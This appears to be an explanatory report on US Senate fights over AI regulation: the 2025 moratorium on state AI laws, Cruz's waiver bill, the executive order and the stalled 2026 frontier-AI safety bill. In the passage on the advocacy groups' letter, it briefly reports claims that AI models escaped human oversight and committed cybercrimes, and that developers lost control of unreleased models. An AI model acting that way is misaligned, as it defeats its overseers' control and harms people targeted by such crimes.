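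Other Republicans opposed the moratorium outright. Josh Hawley called it "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors". Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against the unauthorised use of a person's voice and image, which matters a good deal to Nashville's musicians. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some senators also worried about the broadband money. Attorneys general from both parties, representing 40 states and territories, had written against the House version in May, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

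Cruz and Blackburn then negotiated a compromise, which the Congressional Record (2025) for 30 June prints in full. The compromise cut the pause to five years and attached it to $500 million in new broadband funding. States could keep enforcing general laws, such as those on child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's likeness, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A child-safety law aimed specifically at chatbots might well have failed that test. The wording also gave some basis for the worry about existing grants. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced a forbidden law, federal officials could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit withdrawals to the new money.

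Blackburn backed out of the deal. She said in a statement to MeriTalk (*Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*) that Congress could not block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

### The vote to strike it

The vote came early on 1 July, during an amendment session of about 27 hours. Thune obtained unanimous consent to consider the Cruz-Blackburn compromise first and Blackburn's amendment to delete the whole provision second. Cruz called up the compromise, told the Senate that his partners in the deal had abandoned it a couple of hours earlier, and withdrew it. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

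The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, according to roll call 363 in the Congressional Record. Thune and Cruz voted yes, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only no vote. Klobuchar, Thune's partner on the 2023 bill, had co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment, according to another page of the Congressional Record (2025).

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz had been fighting for a moratorium until that night, and he said many colleagues preferred not to vote on it at all. Once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters gained nothing by voting for a losing position. Thune also had to protect the far larger budget bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reported that the Senate passed that bill 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more Republican would have defeated it. Thune's vote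 is therefore better evidence that he put the budget bill first than that he changed his mind about state AI laws.

While discussing taxes and spending before the amendments began, Thune had told the Senate that state and local governments were "closer to the people and can make better decisions". Republicans who opposed the moratorium were making much the same argument about AI.

### Cruz's waivers and Thune's duties

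Cruz tried again on 10 September 2025 with a framework for AI policy that he, too, called "light-touch". One of its five parts aimed to prevent burdensome state regulation, but he did not explain what federal standard would replace the state laws, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. He turned only one part into a bill at the time, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request temporary waivers from federal regulations.

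A company would have to explain the benefits of a waiver, list the foreseeable risks and show that the benefits outweighed them. An agency that approved the request would have to identify how consumers would be protected. Waivers would last two years at a time, and the company would have to report any incident that harmed people or the economy. Consumers would keep their right to sue for damages. Every year the White House science office would ask Congress to amend or repeal the rules that the programme had shown to be unnecessary for safety.

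Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced the light-touch approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects".

Thune's self-driving car bill and his 2023 AI bill had also allowed exemptions, but only for products at least as safe as the standard required. Cruz's test was looser because a company could argue that a product's benefits outweighed its added risk. Thune's 2023 bill would also have created modest new federal duties, while Cruz's would have waived existing federal rules case by case and added no general duty for AI developers. Cruz's bill would have done little about the AI laws companies complained of most, since those were state laws.

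### The defence bill and the executive order

In November the White House and House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach proposals that cannot pass alone. Unlike a reconciliation bill, it can carry almost any policy, but in practice it needs 60 Senate votes, which meant Republicans needed Democratic support. On 20 November Senator Ed Markey sent a letter urging fellow Democrats to commit to opposing the defence bill (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025).

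Thune was cautious about the AI moratorium the White House was pushing. "That's controversial, as you know," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*, adding that "both sides are kind of dug in". He said he thought the White House was working with members of both chambers on something that "preserves states' rights". He was describing the talks, and he neither rejected preemption nor made states' rights a condition of his own support. He appears to have still thought the votes were missing.

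Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Two weeks later, Thune brought the bill to the floor without the provision. In *NDAA Prioritizes Readiness, Deterrence, and Safety* (2025), he praised the bill as the product of a bipartisan process for the 65th year running. The Senate approved it on 17 December, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

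Trump had already signed an executive order on 11 December calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order did not need a Senate vote, so Thune did not have to schedule one. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) pointed out that a president cannot cancel state laws, because only Congress can legislate to override them. The order instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered a problem. It also threatened some federal grants, including broadband money. Cruz and Scalise backed the order and Markey called it "irresponsible", according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

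The order had little early effect. By June 2026, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under it, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### Is preemption without a federal standard light regulation?

Supporters of preemption point to a real problem, the patchwork of state AI laws. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 40 states enacted some, according to LexisNexis (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in the Senate that conflicting state laws favour the biggest technology companies because they can afford the lawyers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) made a similar case on behalf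 of small businesses.

The number of state bills does not measure the burden, though, because many never pass and some laws are harder to comply with than others. Conflicting rules about how to build a model would be costly, since a developer cannot sensibly train a separate one for every state. It is much easier for an employer to tell applicants about a hiring tool in a state that requires it and not in one that doesn't.

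The argument about China is harder to assess. When Trump signed the order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We have the lead, we've got to maintain it," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. American companies had kept that lead while states were passing AI laws, but many of the laws were recent, and their costs could still have grown.

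Critics reply that Congress should write a national standard before it removes the state ones. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said after the July vote that states could fight robocalls and deepfakes while Congress worked on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Chamber of Commerce also wanted a federal framework, so much of the dispute was about whether to pass one before removing state laws. The order matters because companies that already have relief from state laws have less reason to accept federal duties. Five Democratic senators made a similar argument about the AV START Act in 2018.

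Under the moratorium, federal laws on fraud and discrimination would still have applied to AI, as would the Take It Down Act and, under the Cruz-Blackburn text, many general state laws. Critics who said it would leave AI wholly unregulated were exaggerating, but they were right about duties written specifically for AI. The AV START Act would have required safety reports from carmakers in exchange for blocking state rules, while the moratorium would have required nothing of AI companies. It was also not risk-based, because it would have treated a state law on trivial uses of AI the same way as one on catastrophic misuse.

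In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have plans for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack. Under the Senate's version of the moratorium, California could have enforced that law only by giving up federal broadband money. By June 2026, Congress had passed no equivalent, but Illinois lawmakers had sent their governor a bill that went further than California's law by requiring independent audits of whether developers follow their plans.

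## The 2026 negotiations over a frontier AI bill

Thune's 2023 bill set requirements for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running a power grid. In 2026 he negotiated with Klobuchar and Cruz over a bill that instead focused on the abilities of frontier models and the catastrophes they might make possible. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Cruz had written on X that the three were working on biological and nuclear threats. Two years earlier, Cruz had threatened to oppose a batch of AI bills that apparently included Thune's.

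Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Thune spoke of reintroducing his old bill and that aides said the new one built on it. That understates the change, because a frontier bill imposes duties on developers based on what a model can do, before any customer has chosen a use for it.

### From the summer talks to the September alarm

In June, Cruz said a planned markup of AI bills was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He reportedly hoped to hold it on 29 July, and IAPP expected him to want the administration's approval first. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

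The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the deal on hold, according to a report by the political outlet Punchbowl, summarised by the financial news service Newsquawk.

The subject became urgent in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he had quit partly because the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 14 September AI shares fell worldwide after the heads of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Recent cyber incidents had already raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse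 (2026) cites sources who said Coxon's resignation was the senators' main motive. The resignation probably sped up work that Thune and Klobuchar had been doing in some form since 2023.

### Thune between Trump and the AI companies

When the Senate returned from a five-week break on 14 September, reporters asked Thune whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He replied that there were "potential consequential risks" and, speaking of frontier models, said "guardrails there make sense to me", according to Kight and colleagues. He also complained about people who encourage a "worst-case-scenario-type conversation" and brought up the race with China.

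Nine days later Thune was a little more direct, saying "I do think that the threats are real" in an interview with Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, before adding that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering". He did not accept in either remark that AI could cause human extinction, but both commit him to the view that Congress should act on dangers from the most capable models, which his 2023 bill had barely addressed.

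That put him at odds with the president. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to leave the matter to the industry. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said on 15 September, according to Roll Call. He argued that companies that wanted to slow down should do so, but conceded to reporters that "we may need to do something".

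One weakness in Johnson's argument is that a company slowing down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so it may carry on even if its leaders think the pace is dangerous. A legal duty on every American frontier developer would reduce the pressure from American rivals but not from Chinese ones. Johnson was also arguing mainly against a moratorium on AI development, which Thune had not proposed.

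Thune played down the disagreement with Trump. He told Kight that the two had spoken privately a few weeks earlier, that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, and that Trump was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise". Thune understood Trump to want companies and experts to find ways to secure their systems before Congress or the administration stepped in. Only Thune's account of the conversation is public, and he had reason to present Trump as persuadable, since few Republican senators would vote for a bill they expected the president to veto.

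Thune was hearing the opposite argument from industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called him to discuss AI safety before issuing his latest public warning, and they also talked about Thune's bill.

### What the draft would have required

The senators had not published the draft by mid-September, so its contents are known only from what they, their aides and lobbyists told reporters. These accounts match on the main idea but differ on how much power the government would get.

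The central provision was a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Two Senate aides described it to Reuters, according to Stan, as a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would apply only to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. A duty of care does not list the tests a company must run. Courts have long used the same idea in negligence cases, deciding after an accident whether the defendant was careful enough. It adapts easily to new technology, but a court ruling after an engineered pandemic would be a poor remedy.

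Other reported provisions would have let the government act earlier. The negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan. Kight wrote that companies would also have to report serious risks from frontier models and produce plans to address them.

The most striking provision would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the federal courts would be involved, and according to Stan's summary, a company could challenge a decision there. Thune's earlier bills did not let officials hold up a release over a company's safety report, and the 2023 bill allowed deployment bans only as a penalty for intentional violations. Blocking a model because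 it is dangerous, even if its developer has broken no rule, would have been a clear exception to Thune's usual approach.

It is uncertain whether Thune had accepted a blocking power. The aides said the extent of the government's power was still under discussion, and Kight's summary of the bill after the interview with Thune does not mention a power to block. Klobuchar may have wanted it more than Thune did. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) reported only that the proposal "could" give the government more authority to test models and intervene.

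Stan also reported that the draft would override state AI laws. This would have been a better deal for the states than the 2025 moratorium, because federal duties would have replaced at least some of the state rules. How much better depended on which state laws it overrode. A federal law on catastrophic risk could reasonably displace California's SB 53, which addresses the same risks. If it also displaced state laws on hiring tools or chatbots for children, it would have removed those protections without replacing them.

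### Should testing before release be mandatory?

Thune told Kight that Klobuchar was trying to recruit more Democrats, including Chris Coons of Delaware and Maria Cantwell, before they reintroduced the bill. One of the two obstacles he named was testing before release, which the draft made voluntary and Democrats wanted to require. Klobuchar seems to have wanted the requirement too, since she said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

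Cantwell took no part in the talks, although she had given feedback earlier. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she made her concerns public on X on 9 September. She opposed a light-touch approach in general, and opposed overriding state law if the federal standard was too weak. In a Senate speech on 15 September, she called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and urged colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants".

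The next day a coalition of at least 18 organisations made a similar case in a letter to Thune and Schumer, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. At a minimum, they wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. They cited incidents that summer in which, they said, AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Companies had since promised more openness, but the groups objected that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

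Optional testing has some advantages. Government testers may lack the staff to examine every model promptly, and compulsory tests with a power to block releases would amount to licensing, which Thune has opposed throughout his career. Developers also have some reason to volunteer, because a government test could later help them show they had taken reasonable care. Josh Hawley said the administration was already doing some informal testing.

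The case for mandatory testing is stronger, however. Companies that are careless or have a worrying result to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and a careful company that does volunteer may lose time to a rival that doesn't. Optional testing would also weaken the draft's blocking power, because officials would often have to judge a model on evidence chosen by its developer. Thune's usual worry about burdening small firms hardly applies, since the rule would initially cover about three very large ones.

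The letter's signatories also raised a problem missing from the debate about testing before release. They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A company can run a new model internally for months, and a test just before its public launch would come too late to prevent an accident during that time. The groups therefore asked for evaluations of AI development as well as of finished models, but they did not explain what the binding standards should say, which is the hardest part.

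### Should the Commerce Department write rules?

The other obstacle was Cantwell's request to give the Commerce Department *rulemaking authority*, the power to issue regulations with the force of law, normally after publishing a draft and considering public comments. Thune worried that this could make the executive branch too powerful.

It was reasonable to worry about a broad grant of power when Trump insisted that he alone should have authority to regulate AI. The next administration would also inherit that power and might use it quite differently. But Thune had accepted rulemaking before, in his 2023 bill and in the 2018 compromise on self-driving cars.

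The objection is also hard to reconcile with a power to block models. Without published rules, an official who can block a release has more discretion, and companies have less idea of what will satisfy him. Rules are easier to update than statutes, which matters if, as Thune admitted in 2025, Congress cannot know what will work years ahead. Courts can strike down rules that go beyond the statute, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of unclear wording.

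Cantwell's proposal also had a weakness, because the Commerce Department might write weak rules or none under a president who called AI risk a hoax. If the same law had already overridden state laws, the result would have been the weak national standard she was trying to prevent. Congress could have met both concerns by writing the minimum requirements into the law, setting a deadline for the rules, and delaying the override of state laws until the rules took effect. Published accounts don't suggest that the negotiators worked out such terms.

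### Two rival bills

Members of both parties had already introduced other bills on frontier AI. The broadest came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal had moved from their 2023 licensing framework to a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The original 2025 version would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in the testing programme.

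| | Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft | Obernolte-Trahan bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a model | The developer, with government testing if it opts in | The developer, under a safety framework it must publish | The Energy Department |
| Who can stop a release | The government, subject to challenge in court, according to Senate aides | No such power reported | The government, if the developer does not take part in testing (2025 version) |
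| State AI laws | Overridden, scope unsettled | Laws on AI development overridden for three years | No override reported |

The Obernolte-Trahan bill is closest to Thune's earlier work because it relies on companies to describe their own risks and precautions in public. Trahan said it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than in the national security agencies. Its preemption expires after three years, the kind of limit Democrats had wanted in the AV START Act. The preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call.

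Hawley and Blumenthal took the opposite view on testing and asked congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Their choice of the Energy Department makes practical sense because its laboratories already do nuclear weapons research and have experience with secret and dangerous information. The reported Senate draft fell between the two bills. It gave the government more power over a release than Obernolte and Trahan's bill did, but did not guarantee that the government would have its own test results when using it.

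### The talks stall

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. Thune spoke to Klobuchar about it on 12 September and said on 14 September that he hoped to reintroduce it soon. By 15 September he was less confident, telling reporters "we'll see" whether it "gets any traction".

Thune got little help from his own party. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote, and several senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly party lunch. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called an AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and probably for the rest of the year, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He planned to seek unanimous consent for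 a narrower bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies.

On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. By then the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described it as relatively toothless.

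Thune's control of the Senate calendar was of limited use because he had no finished bill to bring to the floor and would have needed Democratic votes to pass one. Trump's public hostility made it harder to find the Republican votes he also needed. Cantwell unveiled a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. As of early December, there was no sign that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had introduced their bill.

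### What the midterms changed

Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats and their majority in the November elections, according to Salina Post's *Republicans elect leaders for the 120th Congress* (2026). Republican senators re-elected Thune as their leader on 10 November. He ran unopposed, although some members had wanted to postpone the vote. He will become minority leader when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, as Skinner reported in *What Trump has said of John Thune as Senate Minority Leader* (2026).

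A minority leader does not schedule floor votes, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line for it. If she takes the post, she will decide which AI bills reach a markup, although she took no part in the 2026 talks. Thune, who had sought her support for his own text, will then have to negotiate over hers.

Democrats had not settled on a plan by late November. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that they were debating how to set up guardrails fast. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a "day-one plan" in a 19 November letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of models, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules for holding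 companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build more capable successors. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already asked Thune and Schumer for a select committee.

These ideas go well beyond anything Thune has supported, and he will still be able to obstruct them. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. Even then, Republicans could block a bill unless at least four of them voted for it. Hawley, who already wants government testing, is an obvious candidate. Democrats would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Thune could supply more Republican votes than Hawley and might have a better chance of persuading Trump to sign, but he would probably ask for optional testing or limits on the Commerce Department's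 powers in return.
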